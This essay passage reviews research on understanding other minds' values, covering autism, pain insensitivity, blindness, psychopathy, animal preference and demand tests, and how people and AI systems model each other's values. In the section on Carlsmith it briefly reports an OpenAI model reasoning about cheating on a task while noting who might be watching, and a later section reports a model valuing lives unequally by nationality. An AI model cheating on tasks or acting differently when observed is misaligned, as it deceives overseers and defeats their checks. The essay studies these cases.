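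In experiments with both autistic and non-autistic observers, only the non-autistic observers have tended to understand their own group better. In one experiment that Cheang and colleagues describe, people animated triangles to show one character coaxing, mocking, seducing or surprising another. Non-autistic viewers understood the animations better when the animator was also non-autistic, while autistic viewers did equally well with animations by either group. Sheppard and colleagues cite two studies with both kinds of observer in which autistic people had no advantage in understanding their own group.

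Autistic people do report such an advantage. Sheppard and colleagues surveyed 139 autistic and 209 non-autistic people about how well they read others. The non-autistic group thought they read non-autistic people better (d = 0.69), and the autistic group thought they read autistic people better (d = 0.54). They may be right, since laboratory tasks capture only a small part of everyday social life. But self-reports can be unreliable, as with the couples who thought they had got more than twice as many answers right as they had.

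Outsiders can see some of the friction too. Jones, Botha and colleagues (2023), in *Non-autistic observers both detect and demonstrate the double empathy problem*, showed videos of five-minute conversations to 102 non-autistic students, who didn't know which speakers were autistic. On a scale from 1 to 8, the students rated the smoothness of conversations between two non-autistic people at 5.13 on average, compared with 4.72 for two autistic people and 4.60 for mixed pairs. Only the difference between non-autistic and mixed pairs was statistically significant, so the students did not clearly distinguish mixed conversations from those between two autistic people.

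Most of this research measured something other than values:

| Study | What it measured | Does it concern values? |
|---|---|---|
| Eyal and colleagues, first 15 experiments | Emotions, fake smiles and lies | No |
| Eyal and colleagues, most later experiments | Another person's preferences and opinions | Yes, largely |
| Gilbert and colleagues | How much people would enjoy an event themselves | Partly |
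| Crompton and colleagues, 2020 and 2025 | Details of a story, and rapport | No |
| Cheang and colleagues | The strength of another person's emotion | Only indirectly |
| Sheppard and colleagues | People's beliefs about their own mindreading | No |
| Jones and colleagues | Observers' impressions of a conversation | No |

Noticing that a friend has become sad gives an observer a clue about what the friend cares about, so the entry for empathic accuracy isn't a plain "no." But the sadness alone doesn't show whether she is sad about losing a job or about how little losing it matters to her.

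Mismatched signals could also explain much of the misunderstanding, even if the two people don't differ in what they can simulate. *Communication in Autistic Adults* (de Marchena, Cuneo and colleagues, 2025) reports that more mutual eye contact and small signs of listening, such as "mhm", go with better rapport between non-autistic people, while less of both goes with better rapport between autistic people. Autistic people also often consider it polite to ask questions to check that they have understood, but non-autistic people can take these questions as a challenge to their authority.

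In *The social self*, Vogeley, Wünsche and Jording (2026) suggest that neither side notices the mismatch. Non-autistic people unconsciously produce many glances, gestures and tones of voice and expect the same in return, while autistic people unconsciously send and expect fewer of these signals. If Daniel were autistic and Ruth were not, she might infer from his flat tone that he didn't care about getting credit for his analysis. Her prediction could then be wrong even if she simulated an indifferent man perfectly.

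If signals are the main problem, changing the form of communication should help. Jones and colleagues cite earlier findings that non-autistic people quickly form unfavourable impressions of autistic people, but not when they only read a transcript. Vogeley and colleagues also think that written or delayed conversation may suit some autistic people better, though they warn that losing nonverbal signals can create new ambiguities. These findings are about impressions and comfort, so they don't prove that people predict each other's values better in writing. But they make it risky to count the double empathy problem as evidence for empathic inference, because people with similar minds can also misunderstand each other when they haven't learned each other's signals.

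### Judging pain without having felt it

Comparisons of whole groups leave unclear which differences matter. People who lack one identifiable part of ordinary experience provide a sharper test. If Yudkowsky is right about empathic inference, an observer who lacks a feeling should have trouble judging it in others.

People with congenital insensitivity to pain can burn a hand or break a bone without feeling pain. Nicolas Danziger, Kenneth Prkachin and Jean-Claude Willer tested twelve of them in a 2006 study called *Is Pain the Price of Empathy?* When the researchers described painful situations, the patients' estimates of how much each would hurt did not differ from a control group's. The patients were also about as likely as the controls to infer pain from facial expressions.

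The two groups differed in their responses to video clips of painful events in which the victim showed no visible or audible reaction. The patients gave significantly lower pain ratings, their ratings varied more, and they reacted with less distress. So observers who had never felt pain could judge it fairly normally from a description or a face, but did worse when the event itself was the only clue.

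This fits the similarity claim quite well. Someone who has shut a finger in a door can draw on that memory while watching a clip, and the patients had no such memory. It also resembles Benson-Tilsen's prediction that a dissimilar observer copes in familiar situations but has trouble when it must work something out for itself.

The size of the disadvantage in understanding values is harder to judge. Values are a matter of ranking, and an observer who underestimates every injury by the same amount will still rank a broken leg above a stubbed toe. The greater variation in the patients' ratings suggests that at least some of their rankings were also wrong. But twelve patients is a small group, and similar averages on the other tasks don't establish that each patient was as accurate as each control.

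Among the patients, those with more emotional empathy rated other people's pain higher. The researchers found no such relation in the control group. Perhaps people who have felt pain can judge it from experience, while people who haven't must rely on a more general concern for how others feel. The patients would then be using a concern they share with other people to make up for the experience they lack.

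A brain-imaging study that Danziger published with Isabelle Faillenot and Roland Peyron in 2009 supports this reading. When patients saw other people in pain, their anterior insula and part of their cingulate cortex responded normally. These regions usually respond both to one's own pain and to that of others. The patients had never felt pain from such injuries, but much of the brain system that reacts to unpleasant things still worked.

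### Reasoning about colour without sight

People born blind have never experienced colour, and philosophers such as John Locke doubted that they could really understand it. On this view, a blind person might memorise that marigolds are yellow, as one memorises a telephone number, without understanding what colour is or why things have the colours they do.

Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues found nearly the reverse in *Shared Understanding of Color among Sighted and Blind Adults* (2021). Blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to say that a banana is yellow or a stop sign is red, but they reasoned about colour in much the same way. Both groups thought two bananas were more likely to match in colour than two cars. They also expected two stop signs to match, because a stop sign's colour serves a purpose. Both groups made similar inferences about invented objects and gave similar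 explanations.

The objects were invented, so the participants couldn't have memorised the answers. They had learned something general enough to extend to new cases. Someone born blind could work out that a town's stop signs should all be the same colour, even if she wasn't sure which colour.

The blind participants presumably learned most of this from conversation and reading. The gaps in their knowledge fit that explanation, because people have plenty of reasons to discuss why road signs match but rarely tell each other that bananas are yellow. An observer that depends on what people say may understand the reasons for something but miss facts that people find too obvious to mention.

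A sighted person who corrects a blind friend about the colour of bananas can point to bananas, and other people will agree with her, but nobody can point to what someone wants in the same way. So although the study shows that an observer can acquire a rich theory of something it can't experience, it doesn't show that learning about values would be as straightforward.

### Moral judgement in psychopathic offenders

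Psychopathy involves shallow emotion and a lack of guilt and concern for others. If people need such feelings to know what others consider wrong, people with severe psychopathy should be confused about morality, not just indifferent to it.

James Blair reported evidence of such confusion in 1995. He asked ten psychopathic and ten other offenders about moral violations, such as hitting someone, and violations of convention, such as talking in class. Most people say that hitting would be wrong even if no rule forbade it, but that talking would be fine if the teacher allowed it. The psychopathic offenders did not draw this distinction. Oddly, they treated the breaches of convention as moral violations too, perhaps because they were trying to look reformed.

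In 2012, Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl had 109 imprisoned offenders sort acts into moral wrongs and breaches of convention. They used a forced-choice format so that nobody could look good by calling every act morally wrong. An offender's total psychopathy score did not predict how well he sorted the acts, but some individual components of psychopathy did, and so did IQ. The researchers concluded that the evidence was insufficient to say that psychopathic people can't know what is morally wrong.

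*Psychopaths Know Right from Wrong but Don't Care* (2010), by Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser, compared how 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 healthy volunteers judged moral dilemmas in which harming one person would save several others. All three groups thought it less acceptable to cause the harm through direct physical contact than from a distance, and the psychopathic group's pattern of judgements was the same as the other two groups'.

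A comparison of 14 people with 35 can easily miss a difference. By a standard calculation, it has an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if the gap is nearly as large as the typical spread within a group, which most psychologists would call a large effect. In 2012, Michael Koenigs and colleagues did find that psychopathic prisoners with low anxiety were more willing than other prisoners to approve of direct harm. So the claim that psychopathic offenders judge dilemmas normally is less secure than the title of the 2010 paper suggests.

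These dilemmas also measure people's own moral judgments rather than their understanding of other people's. Cima and colleagues asked people what they themselves thought acceptable, not what others would think. A psychopathic offender might have no objection to pushing someone off a bridge but say that it is wrong because he knows that this is the expected answer. Researchers who study moral feeling would regard that as a serious flaw. But an offender who can reliably give the expected answer to a dilemma he has never heard before understands other people's moral values, whatever he feels about them. Koenigs's result has a related problem, because someone who approves of the harm may know that most people don't.

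Aharoni and colleagues' task comes closer to testing knowledge, and their study was the largest of these. The link with IQ suggests that general ability helps people recognise moral violations. But it does not show that ability replaces feeling, since IQ may also have helped the less psychopathic offenders. Offenders with high psychopathy scores also still feel some emotion, whereas the pain patients feel no pain.

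### How much these people still share

One objection is that all these people are human. Someone born blind has the same kind of memory, language and social emotions as her sighted neighbours. The patients who lack normal pain still know grief, fear and disappointment, so they understand what it is to want something to stop. Each group is missing one part of ordinary human experience and can use the others to make up for it, whereas an alien might have no counterpart to any of them.

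They also grew up among people who had what they lacked. A child who can't feel pain hears thousands of warnings about stoves and stairs, and sees other children cry. By adulthood she has had decades of instruction in her own language from people trying to make themselves understood. These groups' success might therefore depend as much on language as on anything about their minds, and the studies don't separate the two.

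The objection is right about aliens, but it has less force against the specific prediction of empathic inference, which is that people will struggle to judge a state they have never been in, however much else they share with the person they are judging. The pain patients and the blind participants each lacked such a state, yet they did well on most of what the researchers asked them. They must have used another method, or simulated with some substitute for the missing state. Either way, an observer can judge a state in others without ever having been in it.

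The two explanations have different implications for observers whose minds differ more from ours. If the patients estimated pain by recalling other unpleasant experiences, they relied on having broadly human feelings, and observers with fewer of those feelings should do worse. If the patients had learned a general theory from what people said, observers without those feelings should still succeed as long as they can learn from language. Researchers could try to distinguish between these explanations by testing people who lack several kinds of experience at once, but such people would be rare and would still be human in every other respect.

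The hardness claim looks false for differences as small as these. Observers with ordinary human intelligence used words and faces to judge pain they had never felt, and reasoned about colours they had never seen. A weaker form of the similarity claim still holds. Having the same experience clearly helped when the evidence was poor, as in the clips with no visible reaction, but made little difference when other people had already described the relevant facts.

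## How well people read the values of animals and AI systems

Animals differ from people in many more ways than a person who has never felt pain differs from other people, and they can't explain themselves in words. People still judge what animals want, and on farms those judgements affect millions of animals. In 1965 the Brambell Committee, a British government inquiry into intensive farming, criticised the "chicken wire" floors in many hen cages. It thought a hen's foot was badly adapted to gripping the thin hexagonal netting and recommended a heavier rectangular mesh.

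Hughes and Black tested the recommendation in 1973 by letting hens choose between floors. Each cage had two halves with different floors, and the researchers recorded how much time the birds spent on each. The hens had no strong preferences, but overall they slightly preferred the chicken wire (Fraser and Matthews, 1997, *Preference and Motivation Testing*).

This counts less against the committee than it seems to, because the committee was discussing the hens' feet, and a floor can be bad for a hen's feet even if she likes standing on it. But anyone who used the committee's reasoning to predict how hens would rank the floors would have got the ranking slightly wrong, with no reason to suspect the error.

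The idea of asking the animals came from the committee itself. One of its members, the ethologist W.H. Thorpe, described African buffalo that people had captured and penned before releasing them in Nairobi National Park. At nightfall the buffalo came back and tried to get into the paddocks, and one tried to walk through the French windows of the director's office. Thorpe supposed that the park seemed unfriendly to them because it smelled of lions and leopards. He concluded that because they had lived in both places, we could legitimately "ask" them which they preferred. But his explanation attributes to the buffalo what a person would feel in their position. They might also have come back for the food or out of habit, and their return alone doesn't show which.

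### Asking a hen what she prefers

In a preference test, researchers give an animal two or more options, let it move between them or choose repeatedly, and measure how often it chooses each one or how long it spends with it. They can then rely on a record of what the animal does instead of their imagination, but they still have to interpret that record.

In the 1970s, Marian Dawkins tested whether hens prefer battery cages to roomier quarters. When she gave hens free access to a cage and a large pen for 12 hours, they spent a lot of time in the cage and showed no overall preference. She then used a T-shaped maze in which one turn led to five minutes in a cage and the other to five minutes in an outdoor run, and the hens tended to choose the run. These results don't contradict each other, because the tests differed in both the options and the method. *Do hens suffer in battery cages?* (1977)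 also reports that the choice of the run depended strongly on the hens' earlier experience. Hens that had lived in cages tended to pick the cage at first, so an observer who stopped after the first trial would have concluded that they liked cages. A few minutes in the run were enough to change their choice.

Another reason time is a poor guide to value is that hens that can choose among cages of several sizes always spend some time in the ones they like less. Individual hens may differ in their preferences, their preferences may change during the day, or they may just be walking around to check their surroundings.

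Pigs' preferences for straw were so inconsistent that asking whether pigs prefer it turned out to be too simple. The question can only be answered for a particular pig at a particular time. Pigs like straw for rooting in, but hardly care about it while they are eating or drinking. They choose to lie on it when the air is cool and avoid it when the air is warm. A sow's interest rises sharply just before she gives birth, when she would normally build a nest. *What do animals want* (Franks, 2019) makes the general point that preferences vary in strength with time of day, age and season, so it is hard to infer from them what a whole species needs.

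Even the shape of the equipment can reverse a result. In one experiment, sows about to give birth tended to use the narrowest of three stalls, but in another they strongly preferred the widest. The stalls in the first experiment had solid sides and open ends, so the narrow one may have felt more enclosed. Sows could also walk straight through those stalls, but had to back out of the ones in the second experiment.

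Two studies of hens also disagree about whether space or flooring matters more. In *Priorities in the cage size and flooring preferences of domestic hens*, Dawkins (1981) found that hens put flooring first. They entered cages so small that they could hardly turn around to get litter, the loose material hens scratch and dust-bathe in. In *Preferences of domestic hens for cage size and floor types*, Lagadic and Faure (1987) found that litter was a low priority compared with a bigger cage. In an experiment by the same pair, hens had to peck a key to start a motor that enlarged the cage. Fraser and Matthews doubt that this fairly measures how much hens want space, since hens naturally peck for food and walk to get somewhere new.

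This is an example of the planner problem, because each apparatus makes a hen pursue what she wants in a different way. Researchers address it by repeating the experiment with different equipment and a different response from the hen, then trusting the preferences that appear in every version. Watching the same hen in the same maze for longer doesn't solve the problem.

### How hard a mink will push

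A choice shows which option an animal prefers but not by how much. A person may slightly prefer grapes to cherries and strongly prefer a house to a dungeon. Preference tests are especially bad at distinguishing slight preferences from strong ones, because they compare the options on the same animals at the same time and so can detect even very slight preferences.

People can't tell how much a hen wants to dust-bathe by imagining a dust bath, so Dawkins compared that want with hunger, which people understand better. She let hens choose between a cage with litter and no food and a cage with food and no litter, after zero, 3 or 12 hours without food. A hen should switch from litter to food once she is hungry enough, and how hungry she is when she switches measures how much she wants litter. The results suggested that the hens wanted to dust-bathe about as much as they wanted to eat after three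 hours without food.

Demand tests go further by making an animal work for access to something. The best-known example is *Frustrations of fur-farmed mink* (Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough, 2001). Opponents of fur farming had argued that a wire cage must frustrate mink, because wild mink patrol long territories, use several nests and dive for prey. Defenders pointed out that farmed mink are healthy and breed well. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither shows what a mink would give up to get out of the cage.

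Each of 16 mink lived in an ordinary farm cage with doors to seven other compartments. Six held, respectively, a shallow pool, a raised platform, a box of hay for nesting, toys, a tunnel, and unfamiliar objects, such as traffic cones, that changed daily. The seventh was empty, to show how much the mink valued extra space alone. The researchers increased the weight the mink had to push to open the doors from zero to 1.25 kg, in weekly steps of 0.25 kg. A machine counted the mink's visits.

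Suppose, with invented numbers, that one mink responds to a doubled price like this:

| | Visits a day at 0.5 kg | Visits a day at 1 kg | Total pushed a day | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool | 20 | 18 | rises from 10 kg to 18 kg | −0.15 |
| Toys | 20 | 8 | falls from 10 kg to 8 kg | −1.3 |

At the lower price the mink seems to value the pool and the toys equally, but at the higher price a difference appears. Elasticity is the slope of the line when both visits and price are on logarithmic scales, so −0.15 means that a 1% rise in price reduces visits by about 0.15%. Economists find the same pattern with people, who keep buying bread when it gets expensive but put off buying a car.

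Mason and colleagues used elasticity and three other measures. The reservation price is the heaviest door a mink will push to reach a compartment. Total expenditure is the total weight it pushes over the whole experiment. Consumer surplus is the area under the curve of visits against door weight, so it also credits visits the mink would have made even if the door had been heavier. Any one of these measures could mislead, but the pool ranked first on all four. The minks' ancestors had lived in captivity for more than seventy generations.

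The researchers then locked some of the doors for 24 hours and measured cortisol, a stress hormone, in the urine of 14 mink. Cortisol rose by about 50% when the mink couldn't reach food and by about 34% when they couldn't reach the pool, but it didn't rise when they couldn't reach the spare nest or the empty compartment. The hormone result matters because it doesn't depend on the mink pushing doors.

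### What the mink result leaves open

Seven years later, *To swim or not to swim* (Vinke, Hansen and colleagues, 2008), which Cooper co-wrote, reviewed this experiment and others. It agreed that most mink will work hard for a water bath, and *The concept of behavioural needs in contemporary fur science* likewise finds that mink consistently place a high value on one in demand tests. But the 2008 review raises several problems for anyone who wants to say what mink value.

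Individual mink differ in how much they swim. In one study, 14 of 40 mink with a bath never went into it. In another, the number of swims in a day ranged from none to 177 among eleven mink. So "mink love swimming" predicts the average mink's behavior quite well but some individuals' behavior very badly, just as knowing what people generally like leaves you unsure what a particular stranger likes.

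The ranking also covers only what the researchers thought to offer. Hansen and Jensen later let mink press a lever for either a bath or a running wheel, and the mink's demand for the two was equally inelastic. By another measure, they wanted the wheel more. The 2001 experiment included no wheel, and someone thinking about how wild mink live would have had little reason to add one. Inverse reinforcement learning has the same shortlist problem, but the items missing from its list are traits rather than objects.

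The stress result is less certain than the demand result. In a later experiment that Mason also worked on, mink scrabbled to get back to a blocked bath but showed no significant hormone response. Some mink prefer to drink from the bath, so blocking it could also leave them thirsty, which might raise cortisol. A locked door may also be stressful whatever is behind it. Thirst can't explain why mink worked to reach the bath, though, because they did so even when they could drink from a bowl without working for it.

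Mink that have never had water to swim in show no consistent signs of missing it. Vinke and colleagues conclude that mink probably develop the motivation to swim by trying it, rather than being born with the need. On the definition used here, values include how a mind would rank outcomes it hasn't met yet, so an observer who understood an inexperienced mink would predict that it would come to work for access to a pool if it got one. No test on that mink alone can establish this. Researchers learn it from mink that have swum, just as a stranger's report predicted how much a woman would enjoy a speed date.

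Within a limited range, these experiments are evidence against the claim that it is hard to understand the values of a mind unlike one's own. Researchers used weighted doors and some ideas from economics to work out how an animal unlike them ranks several outcomes, without having to imagine wanting to chase fish. It helped that the animals shared hunger and stress hormones with the researchers, because the researchers could use food as a standard for comparison. But this only required them to know that hunger was strong and to be able to measure how long a hen had gone without food.

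The tests show what an animal wants now much better than what it wants in the long term. Fraser and Matthews tell the legend of a wolf that accepted Saint Francis's offer of a quiet, well-fed life in a town, lived there happily for a while and eventually fled in misery. An animal can rank two cages it has lived in but probably not two lives, and its choices become unreliable when it has to weigh a benefit now against one much later. Animal welfare scientists treat this as a gap between what animals choose and what is good for them. For an observer trying to understand the animal's values, it is also unclear whether the animal ranks such outcomes at all.

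### Reading feelings in dogs and frogs

Most people judge an animal by looking at it, not by testing it with weighted doors. In *Barking Up the Wrong Tree*, Molinaro and Wynne (2025) showed people videos of a dog reacting to something pleasant or unpleasant. Some videos were edited to show the dog's reaction to one kind of event against the background of the other. People's judgements of how the dog felt depended more on the scene than on the dog's behaviour. When the dog seemed to be in a happy situation, people thought it was happy, even if they were watching its response to something it disliked.

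People would respond this way if they imagined themselves in the scene or had learned which scenes dogs enjoy, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Judging a dog by the scene would usually work outside the laboratory, where nobody swaps the background, because a dog being offered a treat is generally pleased. It fails when an observer most needs to read the dog, such as when a particular dog hates something that most dogs like.

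People seem to get some information from animal sounds without any context. Filippi and colleagues (2017), in *Humans recognize emotional arousal in vocalizations across all classes of terrestrial vertebrates*, played pairs of calls to speakers of English, German and Mandarin. The calls came from nine species, including treefrogs, alligators, ravens, elephants and humans. Listeners had to pick the call from the more aroused animal, and they did better than chance for every species, apparently by using differences in pitch.

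People recognized arousal very well in recordings of humans, but they did much better with treefrogs than with Barbary macaques, which are monkeys. If they were finding the animal's state in themselves, they should have done better with the macaques, which are closer relatives. A simple rule about pitch explains that pattern better than empathic inference does, though the particular recordings may also have mattered. Arousal is also only intensity. A pig can be highly aroused because food is coming or because a dog is approaching, and someone who hears only that it is excited doesn't know whether it wants more of what is happening.

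A program can also partly infer what an animal wants. In *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022) applied inverse reinforcement learning to mice exploring a labyrinth, some of which were short of water. The ordinary method assumes a fixed reward, but a mouse cares less about the water spout after drinking. Their version therefore describes the mouse's reward as a mixture of a few maps of the maze, in proportions that change over time. Using only the mice's movements, it produced maps that the researchers could interpret for both groups.

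The program has never been thirsty, so this is a fairly pure case of direct modelling. But people still decided that rewards would attach to places and that a few maps would be enough, and they could recognise a map that favoured the water spout because they knew where the spout was. The program also couldn't infer a mouse's preferences outside the maze, such as whether it would rather have company.

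### Whether an AI's concepts match ours

People can ask an AI system that uses language what it wants and get an answer in English, which makes it seem much easier to read than a mink. The answer helps only if its words mean roughly the same thing to the system as to the person asking.

Benson-Tilsen doubts that people would understand an AI's values, because what a goal implies depends on the rest of the mind that has it, and nobody can describe much of that mind. People can reason, invent and plan, but they mostly don't know what enables them to. They can still understand each other because they share these abilities and can use them without explaining them. An AI might have reached human-level ability by other means, and then people would lack the shared abilities that normally make explanation unnecessary.

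In that case people could still get used to the AI's behaviour, but a very capable AI would keep applying its abilities in new ways, so what they had learned would keep going out of date. The alternative is an explicit theory of the AI's abilities. Benson-Tilsen expects this to be very hard to work out, since people haven't managed it for their own abilities.

Benson-Tilsen also makes an exception for activities, such as proof, negotiation and law, that impose the same constraints on anyone who takes part. A mathematician can check a proof without knowing how its author thought of it. If an AI's goals mostly showed up in activities like these, people could predict a good deal about it without sharing its background. The argument also depends on how much an AI shares of what lies behind human thought. It assumes an AI that shares very little, and no one has established that real systems are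 like that.

Yudkowsky discussed a more specific worry with the alignment researcher John Wentworth. He expects an AI's concepts to match ours fairly well where they only serve to predict the natural world, so he wouldn't be surprised if it had a distinct concept of an electron. He expects a worse match for concepts about actions, and the worst for concepts that depend on how the thinker's own mind works, such as "easy to understand". How easy something is to understand depends on how much effort a particular mind has to make. An AI that doesn't make efforts in anything like the human sense might have no such concept, and might instead sort problems by which of several methods solves them.

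He thinks human values are full of concepts like this, since many of the things people want involve their own states, such as being happy, free from pain, or in control of their future. A person could completely understand the goal of a robot that only wants there to be less blue in the world, because both can see blue. By the same reasoning, an AI whose goals referred to its own internal states would be much harder for people to understand.

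Wentworth accepted that an AI wouldn't use "easy to understand" internally as people do, but thought it might still acquire the concept to predict people. Similarly, a person can learn how an AI's concepts apply without using them in her own thinking. The researchers who measured dust-bathing, for example, didn't want dust baths themselves. Another participant pointed out that people's inner workings also differ, so the question is how much difference is too much for understanding. Nobody in the exchange could give a number, and no existing experiment would provide one.

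### What training on human text changes

Unlike mink, language models start from human writing. In a talk in December 2025, Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but was speaking for himself, compared this with evolution. Natural selection favoured creatures that left many descendants, but it couldn't make people want "inclusive genetic fitness", because until recently nobody had the concept. A language model learns concepts such as honesty and helpfulness very early in its training, before developers start shaping how it behaves, so it could come to care about them.

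Carlsmith says that a system can know what a word means without being motivated by it. Even so, if an AI's goals are built from concepts that people have, human observers can at least consider the right hypothesis about what those goals are. He adds that researchers who look inside models often find representations they recognise, but that this evidence is weaker than it looks because researchers are most likely to notice and report the ones they can name.

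Carlsmith also objects to how people use evidence from behaviour. In 2023 an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, behaved very strangely towards some users, and many observers took this as a sign of an alien mind. Carlsmith thinks anyone who treats Sydney as evidence should also count the long stretches in which chatbots behave unremarkably. That seems right, but the two kinds of evidence don't have equal weight. A system with human-like motives would behave well in familiar situations, but so would one with odd motives that training had shaped to win human approval. Good behaviour is therefore evidence of human-like motives mainly when the situation is new. Carlsmith thinks current systems have done fairly well in new situations too.

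Carlsmith doesn't conclude that AI motives are human-like, and thinks it quite plausible that they are strange. One of his examples is the written reasoning of an OpenAI model that was deciding whether to cheat on a task. Phrases such as "disclaim marinade" and "they parted illusions" recur among readable remarks about who might be watching. Carlsmith is unsure how to interpret the passage, but it at least shows that a person may be unable to follow an AI's reasoning even when every word is English. That is a problem for anyone who hopes to understand an AI by reading what it writes.

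Carlsmith's other comparison is with image classifiers, programs that label pictures. Someone can alter a photograph of a gorilla so that the program calls it a school bus, though a person would still see a gorilla. The program evidently doesn't recognise gorillas as people do, but it may still be reliable enough for practical use, including on pictures unlike the ones it learned from. Carlsmith uses this to argue that an AI with odd motives might still be safe, though he grants that such motives make it harder to predict how the AI will act in a given case. An observer's predictions are likely to fail on unusual cases like the altered photograph. Someone who had watched the program label ten thousand ordinary photographs could predict its next label almost perfectly, but wouldn't expect it to call the gorilla a school bus.

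### Predicting what a language model will do

People seem to apply the assumptions they make about one another to language models. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people generalise from a model's answers. They showed participants how a model had answered one question, then asked how likely it was to answer a different one correctly. This kind of guess works well for people. We can safely assume that someone who can solve a hard calculus problem can also add up a restaurant bill.

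Language models of that period didn't follow the pattern reliably, and could succeed at something hard but fail at something that any person with the same skill would find easy. The researchers found that when mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to trust them with. Impressive answers made people overestimate what else a model could do, while weaker models gave them less reason for confidence.

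The models in that study are now old, and later ones make far fewer elementary mistakes, so its results are weak evidence of how often people misjudge a model today. They are more useful as an example of a wrong prior. The participants were intelligent enough, but they assumed that the same abilities go together in a machine as in a person, and one good answer gave them no reason to doubt it. People who had seen many of a model's failures might have learned which abilities go together in it. The study also measured expectations about what a model can do, not what it would prefer. Someone could be quite wrong about a model's arithmetic and still be right about which of two outcomes it would choose.

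### Measuring a model's preferences

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the preferences of language models. Their method is close to a preference test for hens. They described two outcomes to a model, asked which it would prefer, and repeated this for many pairs. The outcomes ranged from a benefit to the model to events that affected large numbers of people. They then looked for a single scale that would explain the choices, using a statistical model that allows for some inconsistency, much as the noisy-choice formula does for Ruth and her tea.

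A model's choices wouldn't fit a scale like this if it answered at random, or if it preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. The researchers found that the choices of larger and more capable models fitted better, which means their preferences were more coherent. The researchers could then use the scale to work out comparisons that nobody had asked about directly, such as how many lives in one country a model would trade for a life in another. Some of these were disturbing. At least one widely used model valued people's lives unequally depending on their nationality. Its developers presumably never intended this, and the model wouldn't state this preference if asked directly.

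If this holds up, it is a striking case of people learning the values of a very different system without simulating anything. They found preferences they wouldn't have guessed by imagining themselves in the model's place. An AI is also a better subject than a hen in some respects, because it can answer a hundred thousand questions without getting tired or learning from the earlier ones, and researchers can describe outcomes to it that they could never produce in a barn.

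But all these choices were a model's answers to questions about hypothetical outcomes. Hens ranked litter and space differently depending on how experiments tested their preferences, and a model may likewise rank outcomes differently when it carries out a task than when it fills in a questionnaire. Its answers can also depend on the wording of a question or the order of the options. Averaging over both orders removes the order effect, but it can make a model that just picks the first option look indifferent.

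Unlike hens, language models learn from text full of people stating preferences, and developers train them to give answers that people approve of. A coherent ranking of a model's preferences might therefore describe what the model pursues, or it might describe a character that the model has learned to portray. In either case, the ranking would pass a test on new questions of the same sort. The difference would show only if the model had to act, and preferably give something up.

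The mink's preferences became clear when they had to push heavier doors. It isn't obvious what the equivalent test would be for a language model, which doesn't get tired and has no body to push with. Researchers could make it sacrifice progress on one task to bring about an outcome it claims to prefer, and increase the sacrifice until it stops. But they would then need to know how much it cares about the task, and they have no benchmark for that comparable to the mink's three hours of hunger.

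## How well AI systems model human values

Language models can also be the observers of human minds. Their architecture is very different from a human brain's, and they began to predict human judgements well while still making mistakes that few people would make. They are therefore the best available test of the claim that another mind's values are hard to understand without shared cognition.

### Predicting what people find appropriate

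Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, paired 37 behaviours, such as belching, flirting and reading, with 15 situations, such as being in church, on a bus or at a job interview. This gave 555 combinations. In 2023, 555 Americans had each rated 50 of these combinations from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), and the researchers report about 40 ratings for each. They asked language models to estimate the average rating for every combination five times, and averaged the answers.

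OpenAI's GPT-4.5 accounted for 89% of the variation in the average ratings. The researchers also measured how far each participant's own ratings were from the average, and counted how many participants each model beat:

| Model | Average error, in points | Participants it beat | Participants it beat with rounded answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
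| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

This comparison favours the models, because the researchers asked them for the average but asked people for their own opinion. The reported precision of the averages implies that individual ratings of a combination typically spread by about 2 points. Someone who knew the average exactly, but gave her own opinion and disagreed with others as much as people usually do, would be off by about 1.6 points. GPT-4.5 could therefore score better than her without a better estimate of the average. Strimling and colleagues reply that people rating appropriateness mostly report what they think the shared norm is. That is plausible for fighting at a job interview, but less so for kissing at the movies, where people's own opinions may differ. A fairer comparison would ask people to predict the average too.

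Even without the contest, accounting for 89% of the variation clearly shows that GPT-4.5 can predict much of what Americans approve of. But averages are easier to predict than individual ratings, because people's quirks cancel out, so the study doesn't show that GPT-4.5 could distinguish Ruth's ratings from her brother's.

Some of the models' mistakes were odd. Americans rated reading in church 6.4 on average, but GPT-4.5 predicted 2.7. The researchers suggest that people thought of hymns and scripture, while the model treated reading as a private distraction. All four models also rated mumbling at the movies too low, perhaps because they didn't account for mumbling disturbing other people less than talking does. GPT-4.5 rated waving to a friend in one's own room 3.0, while people rated it 7.7. The three later models were within about a point of people's rating for waving, but Claude Sonnet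 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated reading in class around 5 points too low. The models tended to err in the same direction, so averaging several of them would remove only some of the error.

All the participants were American, and the researchers warn that the models might do worse with culturally distant societies. This matters for the pass mark because one proposal was to compare an observer with a person predicting a stranger from another culture. If the models did much worse with people who have left little writing to train on, a lack of data would be a more likely cause than the models' architecture, which is the same no matter whom they predict.

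### Predicting individual choices

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) built Centaur to predict the choices of individual people. They collected the records of 160 psychological experiments, in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices, and rewrote each person's session as text. They then trained Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, further on these sessions. Given the instructions and everything a participant has done so far, Centaur assigns a probability to each possible next choice.

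The table shows the typical probability that each program gave to the choice a person actually made. (These are geometric averages, converted from the log-likelihoods that Binz and colleagues report.)

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Psychologists' specialised models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people in familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| A familiar game with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
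| A familiar game with a third option added | 66% | 54% | 38% |

In the first test, Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also did better than plain Llama on logical reasoning, which the researchers had kept out of its training. But the researchers mostly compared Centaur with other programs, so the table doesn't show whether a person could have predicted the choices better than Centaur. As with the study of norms, the participants came mostly from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies.

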